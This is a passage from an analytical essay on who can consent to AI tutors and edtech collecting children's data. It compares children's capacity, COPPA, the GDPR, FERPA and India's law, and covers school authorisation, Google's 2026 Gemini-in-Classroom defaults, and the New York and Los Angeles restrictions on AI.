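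To test appreciation, the teacher asks whether the plan could cause them any trouble. The boy may worry about a stranger watching him. He probably won't foresee that he could stare out of the window while working out a sum, get a high boredom score and have his teacher conclude that he is lazy. The girl can imagine this happening to her. She may find it harder to imagine what the company could do with a term's scores, especially if, like the pupils in the focus groups, she assumes that whatever the school uses must be safe.

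The children show their reasoning when the teacher asks why they would say yes or no. The boy might say only that he wants more interesting sums. If he is unusually thoughtful, he might add that he doesn't like being filmed, and weigh the two against each other. The girl can compare the webcam with alternatives, and might ask why the tutor doesn't just have a button for "I'm bored".

Both can express a choice. The teacher might ask again the next day, since an answer that changes overnight for no reason suggests that the pupil had not decided. The girl's answer is more likely to hold if she gives it in private than if the request appears during a lesson, with friends watching and bonus points for accepting.

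The boy probably lacks the capacity to consent to this, and the girl probably has it. The twelve-year-old in the fractions lesson falls between them. At her age, she could probably decide about a well-explained drug trial, but her capacity to decide about the webcam would depend heavily on how well the teacher explained the scores. Capacity alone would not be enough to establish valid consent for any of them, because the school has power over its pupils.

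### Legal ages and the Gillick test

Data protection laws mostly avoid such interviews by setting an age below which a parent must consent. COPPA sets it at 13. The GDPR sets it at 16 but lets countries lower it to 13. Germany has kept 16, France chose 15 and the United Kingdom chose 13. China's Personal Information Protection Law sets the age at 14, and India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act sets it at 18. The fifteen-year-old could consent to using a webcam tutor at home in France, but she would need a parent's consent in Germany or India.

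Children's abilities can't differ enough between France and Germany to explain the difference in their age limits. Each country has struck its own balance between protecting children and letting them decide. Age limits for medical consent vary just as much. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* (Hein, De Vries and colleagues, 2015) lists 12 in the Netherlands, where parents must also agree until the child is 16, and 15 in Denmark.

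The alternative is to assess the individual child. English law does this for medical treatment under a test named after Victoria Gillick, a mother who lost a 1985 House of Lords case against government guidance that let doctors give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without telling their parents. Under the test, a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves. Because the test is applied to each treatment separately, the same girl might pass for a vaccination and fail for heart surgery. Canada's federal privacy law takes a similar approach to data. Addae and colleagues explain that it sets no fixed age and that consent depends on whether the child is mature enough to understand what an organisation will do with the information. Scottish law combines the two methods, presuming that a child of 12 or over can exercise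 her data protection rights unless there is evidence that she can't.

A fixed age is easy to apply and predictable, but it misclassifies some children on both sides of the line. In the Dutch study, the best single cutoff was 10.4 years, which correctly classified 81% of the children with capacity and 84% of those without. Of the 161 patients, it would have excluded about 19 who could decide for themselves and admitted about 10 who couldn't. Any other age would have done worse overall. A limit of 16 or 18 would have admitted hardly any children without capacity but excluded many who had it.

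Assessing children individually should lead to fewer mistakes, but only if someone does it properly. Hein and colleagues cite evidence that doctors and researchers tend to judge a child competent when they agree with the child's decision. A company that wants a pupil's data would have an even stronger motive to judge the pupil competent. A structured interview reduces this bias but takes 15 to 20 minutes. Holding one for each of the 48 edtech tools an average American student uses would take a school 12 to 16 hours per student. An app that interacts with its users only through a screen could hardly conduct such an interview, and would have to collect still more data about them to try.

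Waligora and colleagues add that people tend to skip vague duties. They describe the Polish part of GABRIEL, a large study of the genetics of asthma, in which nurses took blood from schoolchildren whose parents had agreed. Polish law required written consent from children able to give an informed opinion, but the study plan did not include asking them. Of 706 children aged 6 to 14 who later filled in a questionnaire, 42% said nobody had asked their opinion. Waligora and colleagues argue that a clear minimum age for asking children would make it more likely that they are asked.

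For medical research, Hein and colleagues propose requiring consent from both the child and a parent from age 12 until adulthood, and having professionals assess each child between 10 and 12. Joint consent would also suit data decisions well, because less would depend on setting exactly the right age. COPPA and the GDPR instead transfer the decision from parent to child at a set age, so a child can go overnight from having no formal say to consenting without a parent's formal support.

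For ordinary online services, a fixed minimum age for consent is the only workable rule, and setting it in the early teens is defensible. But a company can't infer from a child's age whether the child has understood a particular request. A 15-year-old needs a real explanation of a feature as unfamiliar as boredom detection as much as a 12-year-old does.

### What a child's refusal should count for

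The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which nearly every country has ratified but the United States has not, gives children a role long before they can consent. Article 5 says that parents should guide a child in line with the child's "evolving capacities". As the child becomes more able, the parent should move from deciding, to advising, to letting the child decide. This fits the evidence better than a single age of consent does, since the abilities that make up capacity develop gradually and at different speeds.

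Article 12 gives every child who can form a view the right to express it in all matters that affect her, and requires adults to give that view due weight according to her age and maturity. This right to be heard is much weaker than a right to decide, but it also requires much less of the child, who needs only a view to exercise it. The nine-year-old can't consent to the webcam, but he can say that he hates being filmed, and the school should take that into account.

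Assent puts this idea into practice, but some ethicists think it makes no sense. Paul Baines, as summarised by Waligora and colleagues, argues that if a child lacks capacity, there is no point in asking for her agreement, and if she has it, she should be able to give full consent. This assumes that the only reason to ask is to obtain a valid decision. Giesbertz and colleagues reply that asking also develops the child's autonomy and helps her and the researcher to communicate. Asking can also bring out facts that adults don't know, such as that the boy covers his face when he is thinking hard.

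A child's refusal of an optional data feature should carry more weight than his agreement. Agreeing exposes him to uses of his data that he can't foresee, but if he refuses, he loses at most a tutor that detects when he is bored. Because refusing does so little harm, there is little reason to demand proof that he has the capacity to decide. If he says no, or keeps putting his hand over the lens, the school should turn the camera off, even if his parents have agreed to it. Medicine is often different, because refusing a treatment can be more dangerous than accepting it. English judges have overridden refusals even by teenagers who could have consented, as the Court of Appeal did in 1992 with a 16-year-old who had anorexia.

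If a nine-year-old objects to an AI tutor storing his answers, the school can reasonably overrule him once it has listened to his reasons. The software can't choose his next exercise without those answers, so he would in effect be refusing the lesson, and few people think a child his age should be able to refuse maths. If he is afraid the whole class will see his mistakes, for instance, the school could keep the record but hide the scores from other pupils.

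## When parents consent for the child

If the twelve-year-old in the fractions lesson can't validly consent, most laws give the decision to her parents. COPPA relies most on their permission. The GDPR requires it in only a few situations, while India will require it until a child turns 18.

### How consent works under COPPA

Suppose the girl's mother wants her to use a for-profit American company's AI tutor at home. The company must send the mother a notice before it collects the girl's data. It may ask the girl for a parent's email address or phone number to do this, but it must delete these details if no consent arrives within a reasonable time. The Federal Trade Commission (2025), the US consumer protection agency, published the current COPPA rule in April 2025. The rule requires the notice to describe what data the company intends to collect, how it will use that data, who else might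 receive it and why, and how the mother can consent.

The company must then verify that the consent comes from a parent. The rule lists nine methods:

- a signed form returned by post, fax or scan
- a card or online payment system that notifies the account holder of each transaction
- a call to a free phone line with trained staff
- a video call with trained staff
- a check of government identification against a database
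- multiple-choice questions too hard for a child of 12 or under in the same household
- photo identification that software and trained staff match to a picture of the parent's face
- an email plus a further step, such as a confirmation message or a phone call
- a text message plus a similar further step

A company may use the email and text methods only if it does not disclose the child's data to others, because these methods make it easier for a child to pose as a parent. The other methods are stronger, but they mostly establish that the person is an adult. A driving licence doesn't show that its holder is the child's parent, and an adult brother with a bank card could probably pass.

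If the mother consents, she can later review the data collected from her daughter, though perhaps not a score the company worked out itself. If she stops further collection or has the data deleted, the company may end the service. If the company adds a feature that estimates boredom from the webcam, it will almost certainly need to send a new notice and get new consent, because the rule requires both for any material change.

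There are some exceptions. For example, a company doesn't need a parent's consent to record a child's voice if it collects nothing else, uses the recording only to answer the child's request and deletes it immediately. A tutor that keeps spoken answers in a pupil's account wouldn't qualify.

### What has applied since April 2026

Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the new rule. The change that matters most to parents is that a company must now get separate consent to disclose a child's personal information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Federal Trade Commission does not count disclosure for money, for advertising or for training AI as integral. The mother can therefore let the tutor store her daughter's answers but refuse to let the company pass the chat transcripts to another firm that trains language models. The company may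 ask for both permissions at once, but she must give each by a separate action, and it can't withhold the tutor because she refuses the disclosure. If the company trains its own model on the transcripts, it discloses nothing to a third party, so it doesn't need the separate consent, and her general consent would have to cover the training.

The text message is the only new verification method. The rule now includes multiple-choice questions and the face match, which the agency had already approved in 2013 and 2015. The agency also dropped the requirement to charge money when a parent verifies by card. An industry compliance programme had told it that when parents were offered the card method, they used it at most 11% of the time, even when they knew they would get a refund.

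*COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect* (Dupree and Bates, 2026) lists other duties that now apply, including a written security programme and written assurances from vendors that they can protect the data. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. State attorneys general can also sue under COPPA (Bloomberg Government, *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids' Privacy Update*). The FTC postponed new provisions on consent given by schools.

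### When the GDPR asks for a parent

Article 8 of the GDPR covers much less than COPPA, the US law it resembles, because it applies only where a company offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent to process the child's data. In an interview for *Emotional artificial intelligence in children's toys and devices* (McStay and Rosner, 2021), Eva Lievens, a Belgian expert on children's rights, says countries justified their age limits for consent by pointing to contract law, COPPA or a neighbour's choice, and almost never to child development.

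Article 8 doesn't cover the tutor in the English school, because the company offers it to the school, and the school relies on its public task. Article 8 may not apply at home either. If a company stores a child's questions to a homework chatbot because it needs them to provide the service, it might rely on its legitimate interests, or on a contract if national law lets the child make one. Article 8 requires a parent's permission only when the company asks for consent, perhaps to estimate the child's mood from the webcam.

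Valerie Verdoodt, another of the lawyers McStay and Rosner interviewed, thinks consent is the only workable legal basis for toys that sense emotion, because a child's interests would weigh heavily against the company's. If she is right, Article 8 is most useful for the data parents are most likely to worry about.

Where it does apply, the company must make "reasonable efforts" to verify that a person with parental responsibility has consented. The GDPR doesn't list approved methods. The EU's data protection regulators have suggested that an email may be enough when the risk is low, and that riskier uses call for more proof. France also requires that a child under 15 and a parent consent together, so a parent can't sign a child up against her will.

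### India's stricter version

The parental consent requirement in India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act extends beyond online services aimed at children. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to prepare.

Under those rules, a company must check that anyone claiming to be the parent is an identifiable adult. It can use identity details it already holds, details the person supplies, or a digital token from an authorised body. As in the United States, this check does little to prove that the adult is the child's parent.

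The Act also bans tracking children, monitoring their behaviour and targeting advertising at them, even if a parent agrees. Schools have an exemption for educational activities and safety. That exemption may not cover a company that sells a tutor directly to families, and software that logs every answer and hesitation looks a lot like behavioural monitoring. India therefore requires parental consent until a later age than COPPA or the GDPR does, but lets parents consent to fewer uses of their child's data.

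### What parents know

For a parent's consent to protect a child as well as an adult's own consent protects the adult, the parent must be informed, share the child's interests and be able to refuse without unacceptable consequences.

Many parents never receive a notice because the child has given a false age. A service for a mixed audience can ask users when they were born and apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13. Several commenters on the draft rule wanted stronger checks, but the Federal Trade Commission declined to require them, saying it lacked evidence on the benefits and burdens.

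Parents sometimes help their children get around age limits. danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai and colleagues (2011), in *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age*, surveyed about 1,000 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Just over a third said that their child had joined Facebook before 13, the site's minimum age, and about two-thirds of those parents had helped to create the account. These parents had approved of Facebook in general, but without the description of data uses that COPPA would have required. The survey is old and concerns social media, so it is only rough evidence about AI tutors.

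Companies may also fail to act on what they know. The US Justice Department sued TikTok in 2024, alleging that it had knowingly let children create accounts and kept their data without telling their parents. TikTok and its Chinese owner agreed in August 2026 to pay $400 million to settle, according to CBS News' *TikTok to pay $400 million to settle claims* (2026). The case may not be over, because in September a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier order against the company, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

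A notice that does arrive may go unread. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), 543 university students signed up for an invented social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and almost all missed a clause in the terms that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. Parents may take such a clause more seriously than students with no children would, but they are unlikely to object to it if they haven't read it.

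Even a parent who reads everything depends on the company to describe its product correctly. Alston & Bird (2025), an American law firm, describes a case against a Chinese maker of toy robots, which the Federal Trade Commission names as Apitor. Children programmed the robots with a free app. According to the agency, the app contained another company's software, which collected the location of Android users, including children, without Apitor telling their parents or getting their consent.

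Parents may also struggle to interpret emotion data. In 2020, McStay and Rosner asked 1,000 British parents about a wearable device that would report whether a child was happy, stressed, angry or sad. While 43% thought it would help them as parents, 42% said they wouldn't know what to do with the information. Sonia Livingstone, who worked on the focus groups on children's understanding of data, warned in an interview for the same study that a parent might misread reports of a child's stress.

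In the same survey, 80% of parents were concerned about who would have access to the data, so most had noticed a central risk. Parents are also likely to understand a notice better than a seven-year-old. But the requirement that parents be informed is met poorly overall, and worst for inferred data.

### Whether parents want what the child needs

Most parents care more about their child than any company does, and they know the child better. A mother may know that her son panics when he is being timed, or that he tells a screen things he wouldn't tell his teacher. She will also live with the consequences if she chooses badly. Parents therefore meet the requirement that they share the child's interests much better than the requirement that they be informed.

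Parental consent is weakest when parents want the data for themselves. In McStay and Rosner's survey, 59% of parents called an emotion-reporting wearable intrusive, but 43% would have been comfortable giving it to their child. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician they interviewed, expects companies to market such products to exhausted parents who want to know why a child is upset. These parents mean well, but they may be giving up the child's privacy for their own relief.

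A fourteen-year-old boy might use an AI tutor at home that estimates his frustration from his typing. He doesn't mind the software making the exercises easier, but his father wants a weekly report on his moods, which the boy wants to keep private.

In the United States, COPPA stopped applying when the boy turned 13, so the company's settings will probably determine whether his father can see the data. Two years earlier, his father could have demanded to see the data collected from his son. In Germany, if the company relied on consent, it would need the father's permission for the mood estimates until the boy was 16. But permitting the company to collect data does not give the father a right to read it. Under the GDPR, that right belongs to the boy, and a father who uses it is supposed to act on his son's behalf, which is hard to claim if the boy opposes the request.

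The father has a good argument, because he may be the person best able to help if his son is in serious distress, and a fourteen-year-old may hide what his father most needs to know. But a weekly report would also cover ordinary bad moods. If the boy knows his father reads it, he may start to hide his frustration from the tutor too, which would make the estimates useless for choosing exercises.

American legislators have had a similar argument about social media. In September 2026, a House subcommittee approved a bill that would require a parent's consent before platforms could process the data of anyone under 16. The bill would also let parents who have a child's account deleted download a full record of the child's data. Roll Call's *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) quotes the Democrat Frank Pallone, who feared that the bill would expose teenagers in bad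 homes to harm "if their private conversations are revealed to their parents". The GDPR makes some allowance for this risk. Recital 38 says that parental consent should not be necessary for counselling services offered directly to children.

For the fourteen-year-old, it is best to decide separately whether the tutor may use mood estimates and what it reports to his father. The boy and his father should each be able to refuse the estimates altogether. If both accept them, the tutor can use them to choose exercises without sending his father a weekly report. An adult should still be told about signs of serious danger, but that adult should not be his father if the signs point to abuse at home. A seven-year-old needs less privacy from her parents and more of their help, so they could reasonably see more.

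### When separated parents disagree

Parents can also disagree with each other. Suppose a ten-year-old American girl lives with her mother during the week and her father on weekends. Her mother consents to an AI tutor that records the girl's voice, but her father objects.

COPPA has no procedure for resolving a disagreement in which a child's mother consents and the father objects. The rule refers to "a parent", so the mother's consent appears to be enough. But the father is also a parent, and can direct the company to stop collecting the child's data and delete what it has. If he does, the company may close the account, but the rule doesn't prevent the mother from immediately opening another.

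The right to review data creates a more serious problem because the father could ask for transcripts in which his daughter may have written about her mother's new partner or said where they now live. The company has to check that he is her parent, but the rule doesn't require it to ask about custody or violence. A company that follows reasonable procedures and discloses the data in good faith is not liable for the disclosure.

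Family law has better rules for deciding when one parent can act alone. In England, either parent with parental responsibility usually can, and a court can settle a dispute. In Germany, separated parents who share custody must agree on matters of considerable importance, while the parent the child lives with decides everyday matters. Using a spelling app is surely an everyday matter, but letting the company keep a child's voice or emotion records for years might not be.

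A company can't settle a custody dispute, so it needs a safe default for when parents disagree. It should switch off optional collection if either parent objects, and keep the basic learning record until the parents or a court decide. Before it releases a child's private remarks to one parent, it should check for signs that doing so could endanger the child or the other parent. This default favours the more cautious parent, but the child loses little because she can still do her spelling.

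### What it costs to refuse

Parents can refuse most easily when the law separates the useful part of a product from the rest, as the 2025 rule does for third parties. A mother can say no to advertising and keep the tutor, but if she refuses to let the company collect the data the tutor needs, the company can close her child's account.

The timing of consent also matters. Josh Golin, a campaigner against marketing to children whom McStay and Rosner interviewed, argues that consent isn't really informed once a family has bought a toy, the child is excited and the parent is downloading the app. In the survey, 30% of parents ranked a description on the box as the most important way to inform them, ahead of the other six options. Verdoodt doubted that a shop could present everything the GDPR requires, but the box could carry a short warning, with the full notice given later. The same reasoning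 applies to a tutor with a free trial, since a child who has built up three weeks of progress will not want to lose it.

Parents find it hardest to refuse at school. Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026) reports that protesters in Chicago objected in November to a Google policy that required schools to enable AI features, such as the Gemini chatbot, if they wanted Google Search. In December, parents from eight states sued to have Gemini removed from Google's education products. Under such a policy, a school could refuse the AI only by giving up Search for all its pupils, so a single parent's objection was unlikely to succeed.

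Parents can often accept the consequences of refusing a home product, particularly before they buy it, but rarely those of refusing one that a whole class depends on.

### Parental authority and its limits

These failures don't show that someone other than parents should decide. A regulator has never met the child, and a company profits from her data. Families also differ for good reasons. One mother may accept a lot of recording because her dyslexic son has finally found a tutor that works for him, while another may want no record kept of her daughter's mistakes. A regulator's bad rule also affects millions of children, rather than the one harmed by a parent's bad choice. Parents are responsible for their children in almost every other respect, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child asks states to respect their role. Erin Houchin, who sponsored the House bill, relied on this idea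 when she said that the bill "puts parents in charge".

This strongly supports letting parents say no and choose between acceptable products, but gives much less support to treating their consent as permission for whatever the notice describes. A father decides whether his daughter travels by car, but the manufacturer must still fit proper brakes. He can't inspect them, and he shouldn't need to. The same is true of a tutor's security and the software that other companies have supplied for it.

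COPPA already reflects this to some extent. The Federal Trade Commission describes the rule against collecting more data than an activity reasonably requires as an outright prohibition that applies even if a parent has consented to more. No commenters on the draft rule disagreed.

The prohibition has a gap because the rule doesn't define "activity". A tutor doesn't need the webcam to help a child practise fractions, but a company that calls the activity "tutoring that responds to your child's mood" can argue that the webcam is necessary. The agency considered a definition that would have covered both single features and whole services, but a company could still have described its product in whatever way made the data seem necessary. A regulator would have to decide whether the child needs the mood feature to learn fractions.

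Some children are recorded without anyone asking their parents. Fraser, in *Back to school, into a new era of children's privacy*, gives the example of a pupil who wears AI glasses to a biology lesson and may record 25 classmates who never agreed to it. A webcam tutor can do the same on a smaller scale. If the girl's friend sits beside her to help with the fractions, the camera films them both, but only the girl's mother has received a notice.

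## When the school decides for the child

A school that adopts an AI tutor decides for every pupil in the class, often without asking any of their parents. Under European law, a state school usually makes this decision in its own right, as a public body with a duty to teach. In the United States, FERPA lets schools share pupils' records with vendors without parents' consent, and the Federal Trade Commission has let schools consent on parents' behalf under COPPA.

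### Why consent at school may not be free

A European school can still ask for consent, and some do, but that consent may not be valid. Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, consent isn't valid where there is a clear imbalance of power. The imbalance has to exist "in a specific case", though, so the recital doesn't rule out consent at school altogether. The EU data protection regulators' 2020 guidelines on consent give the example of a state school that asks to print pupils' photographs in a student magazine. The regulators accept that consent as genuine, provided that pupils who refuse don't lose any teaching or services.

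A Swedish case about attendance turned out differently. In autumn 2018, an upper secondary school in Skellefteå tried using facial recognition to take the register. For three weeks, a camera filmed 22 pupils as they entered the classroom, and software matched their faces to stored pictures. The municipal board that ran the school wanted to save time. Registration took about ten minutes of each lesson, which the board estimated added up to roughly 17,000 hours a year across the school.

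The board argued that it had consent because the parents had explicitly agreed and any pupil could opt out. The Swedish data protection authority rejected this in August 2019. It reasoned that pupils depend on their school for grades, study grants and the chance of further study or work, and that taking attendance is a form of control over them. The authority fined the board 200,000 kronor (about €20,000), when the maximum for a Swedish public body was 10 million kronor.

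The board needed consent because the GDPR restricts the use of biometric data to identify people, and explicit consent is one of the few exceptions. The authority also found that the school could have taken attendance less intrusively and that the board had not properly assessed the risks, so the trial would have broken the law even if the consent had been valid.

Upper secondary school isn't compulsory in Sweden, so the authority's reasoning relies only on pupils' dependence on the school. The twelve-year-old in the English school depends on her teachers in the same way, and she also can't leave. Her parents' agreement might not help much either, since a mother may sign because she doesn't want the school to think her daughter is difficult. In February 2020, a French court took a similar view of a plan for facial recognition at the gates of two high schools in Marseille and Nice. It held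 that a signed form did not show free consent, because the schools had authority over the pupils.

England and Wales have tried to make refusal a real option. Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, a school that wants to identify pupils by their fingerprints or faces needs a parent's written consent. A child's objection overrides that consent, and the school must offer a reasonable alternative, such as paying for lunch by card. A pupil who can pay by card loses almost nothing by refusing, which answers much of the Swedish objection. Schools don't always follow the rules. In 2024 the UK regulator reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which had introduced facial recognition for canteen payments and assumed parents agreed unless they returned an opt-out slip. These rules cover only systems that recognise people, so they wouldn't apply to a webcam that scored boredom without identifying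 anyone.

### The public task and what it leaves a family

European state schools normally rely on the public task as their legal basis for keeping ordinary learning records. This is more honest than asking for consent, because a school that would keep the records whatever the parents answered shouldn't pretend to give them a choice. But the task must have a basis in law, and the school may use only the data it needs for that task. Recording a pupil's answers to teach her fractions fits easily within these limits, while letting the company use them to design a new product is much harder to justify.

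The girl's family can still object on grounds particular to her, and the school must then stop processing her data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If she is dyslexic and the tutor records her slow reading as a weakness in maths, she has a good case for having the school switch off the timing or ignore it. An objection based only on her parents' dislike of AI would probably fail, because it isn't particular to her. Her parents generally can't have the records erased while the school still needs them, and moving her to another school would be very disruptive just to avoid a maths app.

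A complaint to the regulator can achieve more, but it can take years. In 2019 a Danish father complained that his son's school in Helsingør had given the boy a YouTube account without the family's agreement. The Danish regulator investigated the municipality's use of Google's school software and temporarily banned it in 2022. In 2024, about five years after the complaint, it ordered 53 municipalities across much of Denmark to bring their use of the software into line with the law. It found that Danish school law let them share pupils' data with Google to provide the service, but not for some of Google's own purposes, such as developing new features.

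### FERPA's school official exception

Of FERPA's exceptions to written consent, the one for school officials covers much of the software that schools use. The term sounds as if it covers only teachers and principals. Under the Education Department's regulations, a school may also treat an outside company as a school official if the company:

- does work for which the school would otherwise use its own employees
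- is under the school's direct control in how it uses and keeps the records
- uses the records only for the purpose for which it received them, and doesn't pass them on without permission

The school must also tell parents each year whom it counts as a school official and what it regards as a legitimate educational interest.

A fractions tutor easily meets the condition about the type of work, since it sets and marks exercises as a teacher would. Direct control is more doubtful. A large district can set out that control in a contract, but under the department's guidance a vendor's standard terms may be enough if they contain the right provisions. A teacher who clicks "accept" on terms that the company wrote, and may be able to change, has little control.

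FERPA lets American parents stop a school from disclosing their child's name and photograph as "directory information", in a yearbook or sports programme for example, but not from sharing the child's records with a company it treats as a school official. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that individuals can't sue under FERPA. Parents can complain to the Education Department, but its heaviest penalty is to withhold federal money from the school, which would hurt the pupils more than the vendor.

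### School authorisation under COPPA

COPPA presents a problem that FERPA doesn't, because it requires consent from a parent rather than a school. When the Federal Trade Commission issued the first COPPA rule in 1999, it said that schools could act as intermediaries between companies and parents, or as the parents' agents. Its later guidance lets a school authorise collection only if the company uses the data for the school's benefit and for no other commercial purpose. The company must also give the school the notice that it would otherwise give the parents.

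Suppose an American school authorises the fractions tutor. The company may then store a pupil's answers and use them to choose her next exercise. But it must ask her parents before using her chat transcripts to sell summer courses, because the school can't authorise that.

The commission applied this limit in May 2023 to Edmodo, an American company whose platform let teachers set work and message their classes. According to the complaint, Edmodo used pupils' data for advertising, so it needed consent from the parents themselves. It had left schools and teachers to obtain that consent, through terms of service that most of them were unlikely to study, and had not given them the information they needed. Edmodo agreed to settle, and the commission suspended the $6 million penalty because the company couldn't pay. Edmodo had already closed its American service during the investigation. The settlement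 reflects the commission's view that a vendor can't use small print to shift its legal duties onto a teacher, but no court ruled on the point.

At the end of 2023, the commission proposed writing school authorisation into the COPPA rule. The proposal would have required a written agreement that named the person who gave permission, confirmed that person's authority and limited the company to using the data for educational purposes. Companies could have used the data to improve the product, but not for marketing. The right to review and delete a child's data would have passed from the parents to the school.

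In the final rule of April 2025, the commission left all of this out. It said it didn't want to create a rule that might conflict with the Education Department's planned revision of its FERPA regulations, which had been on the department's agenda for several years without a published draft. The commission said it would keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance, and lawyers advised edtech companies to keep following it. Companies had mostly wanted the certainty of a written exception. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, a campaign group, had opposed letting schools consent in parents' place, and the practice continued even though the exception was dropped.

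Federal officials have since turned to screen time and AI. In August 2026, the Education Department told schools that limits on devices were ultimately a local decision, according to *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students* (Sunil, 2026). *Google promises to stop doing students’ homework for them* (Meltzer, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is considering requiring schools that receive internet subsidies to limit technology or let parents opt out. If it does, the funding rule could give American parents a right to opt out that neither FERPA nor COPPA gives them.

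Courts have said little about whether a school can consent for parents. In 2024 a federal judge in California considered a lawsuit by parents against IXL Learning, which makes practice software for maths and other subjects. IXL argued that the case belonged in private arbitration because school districts, acting as the parents' agents, had accepted terms that required it. The judge refused to send the case to arbitration, finding that COPPA didn't let the districts give up the parents' right to go to court. The ruling concerned arbitration, so it doesn't settle whether a school's permission is enough for the data collection itself.

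### What Google changed in August 2026

Google's 2026 changes to Classroom, the software teachers use to set and collect work, are a good test of how much schools decide. The company says 150 million students and teachers use Classroom worldwide. Google (2026) announced on 4 August that its chatbot Gemini would become available in Classroom to students of all ages. Until then, only adult students in higher education could use it there. The change reached the web version on 10 August and mobile devices a week later.

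Google's change gave a pupil access to Gemini only if school administrators had Gemini in Classroom turned on for the pupil's group and had also turned on either the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, a study tool that works from documents. The Gemini in Classroom setting was on by default, so a twelve-year-old could find a new Gemini tab because administrators had earlier approved one of the other tools and left this setting alone. If they had turned the setting off, it stayed off. Reports that Google had turned on Gemini for all students overstated the change.

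When a pupil picked an assignment in the new tab, Gemini could also take in its title, instructions and teaching materials directly from Classroom. An administrator who wanted to allow this only for older students had to put the under-18s in a separate group and switch the feature off for them.

Some schools didn't know that they had anything to decide. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) describes a principal who learned of the chatbot's wider release from the news, although Google said that it had given notice in June. SmarterArticles' blog post *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026) quotes James O'Hagan, who oversees digital services at a Wisconsin district: "The default should be requiring permission, not automatic adoption." His complaint is fair even if Google did give notice, because administrators had approved a set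 of tools for certain pupils and the company then extended what that approval covered. If a company treated a parent's consent to one use of her child's data as consent to another, she would have a strong complaint under COPPA or the GDPR.

### What Google announced in November

Twelve weeks later, Google reversed the default. Chris Phillips, who heads its education business, announced the change on 3 November in a blog post, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026). Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search will be off for pupils' school accounts "until school administrators explicitly turn them on", according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026). The change covers K-12 accounts (kindergarten to the end of high school). It appears to include pupils who already have Gemini, so their schools would have to approve it again.

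The inclusion of Search caused most of the anger. Initial reports said that schools that refused Google's AI would also lose Search. According to SmarterArticles, Google clarified later that day that schools could enable Search without Gemini, but that Search would keep its built-in AI features, such as AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the results. Schools will therefore be able to turn off both products, enable only Search with its AI features, or enable both.

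Google is also adding Guided Learning, a feature that walks pupils through a problem instead of answering it. Meltzer reports that it will replace AI Overviews on school accounts. But *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google as saying that Search will do this when a pupil seeks "certain types of homework help", so AI Overviews may still appear for other searches.

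None of the new defaults had taken effect by early December. CNA's *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (2026) reports that Google will introduce them worldwide, starting in the United States, but has set no date. McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, expects them early next year. Google planned to start testing Guided Learning in selected American schools in late November. Until the new defaults take effect, the August settings apply, and pupils keep Gemini in Classroom unless their administrators have turned it off.

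A less noticed setting matters more for privacy. Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* warns of a new option that personalises recommendations using saved activity and location data. Google is adding it to all accounts, including children's school accounts, and it is on unless someone opts out. SmarterArticles reports that administrators can switch off the recommendations for under-18s, but that doing so neither stops the history setting nor deletes activity Google has already saved.

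Google's defence is that Search and AI are too closely integrated to separate. Phillips told Meltzer that a school that simply wanted AI off could choose "to not have search on at all". Eisha Buch of Common Sense Media called this a "choice that isn't really a choice", and thought schools very unlikely to give up Search. In Los Angeles, the school board member Kelly Gonez accused Google of trying to "hold school districts hostage", according to Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*

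Google isn't strictly forcing schools, because they can use other search engines. But a district that has built its lessons, accounts and laptops around one company can't easily replace a search engine that every pupil uses. The GDPR's test for a person's consent doesn't apply to schools, but it is a useful comparison. Under that test, consent isn't freely given if refusing one thing means losing another that doesn't depend on it. Schools used Search for years before it had AI Overviews, so Google's claim that the two can't be separated reflects how it has chosen to build the product.

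### New York City and Los Angeles

Two of the largest American school systems had already restricted pupils' use of AI. On 2 September, the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI at school for pupils from the city's programme for two-year-olds up to 8th grade, when most are 13 or 14. The moratorium covers the 2026–27 school year and affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the total. High schools may run five supervised trials with at most 50,000 students, and companion chatbots are banned in every grade. The city makes exceptions for assistive technology used by pupils with disabilities, for pupils learning English and for career courses. The city's announcement sets the limit at 8th grade, although Sunil reports that the ban runs through high school.

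The moratorium's restrictions on pupils apply specifically to generative AI, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* on the New York City Public Schools policy page. If the twelve-year-old went to school in Brooklyn, she couldn't use the tutor's chat. She could still do its exercises, within limits on screen time, while the software timed her answers and estimated what she knew. A webcam that scored her boredom wouldn't count as generative AI either, although the city separately forbids staff to use AI to monitor behaviour.

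Los Angeles went further on age, blocking generative AI for all pupils for the same school year while a committee prepares recommendations for the school board. Sunil reports that pupils aged 13 or over could previously use approved tools after taking a digital citizenship course and reading the district's rules. LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) reports that the ban surprised the school board and parents. The district enforces it with software on pupils' laptops and tablets. Merod adds that the district reportedly uses another company's app to block AI Overviews in Google Search. So a large district can sometimes make up for a setting that Google doesn't offer, but this brings in another vendor.

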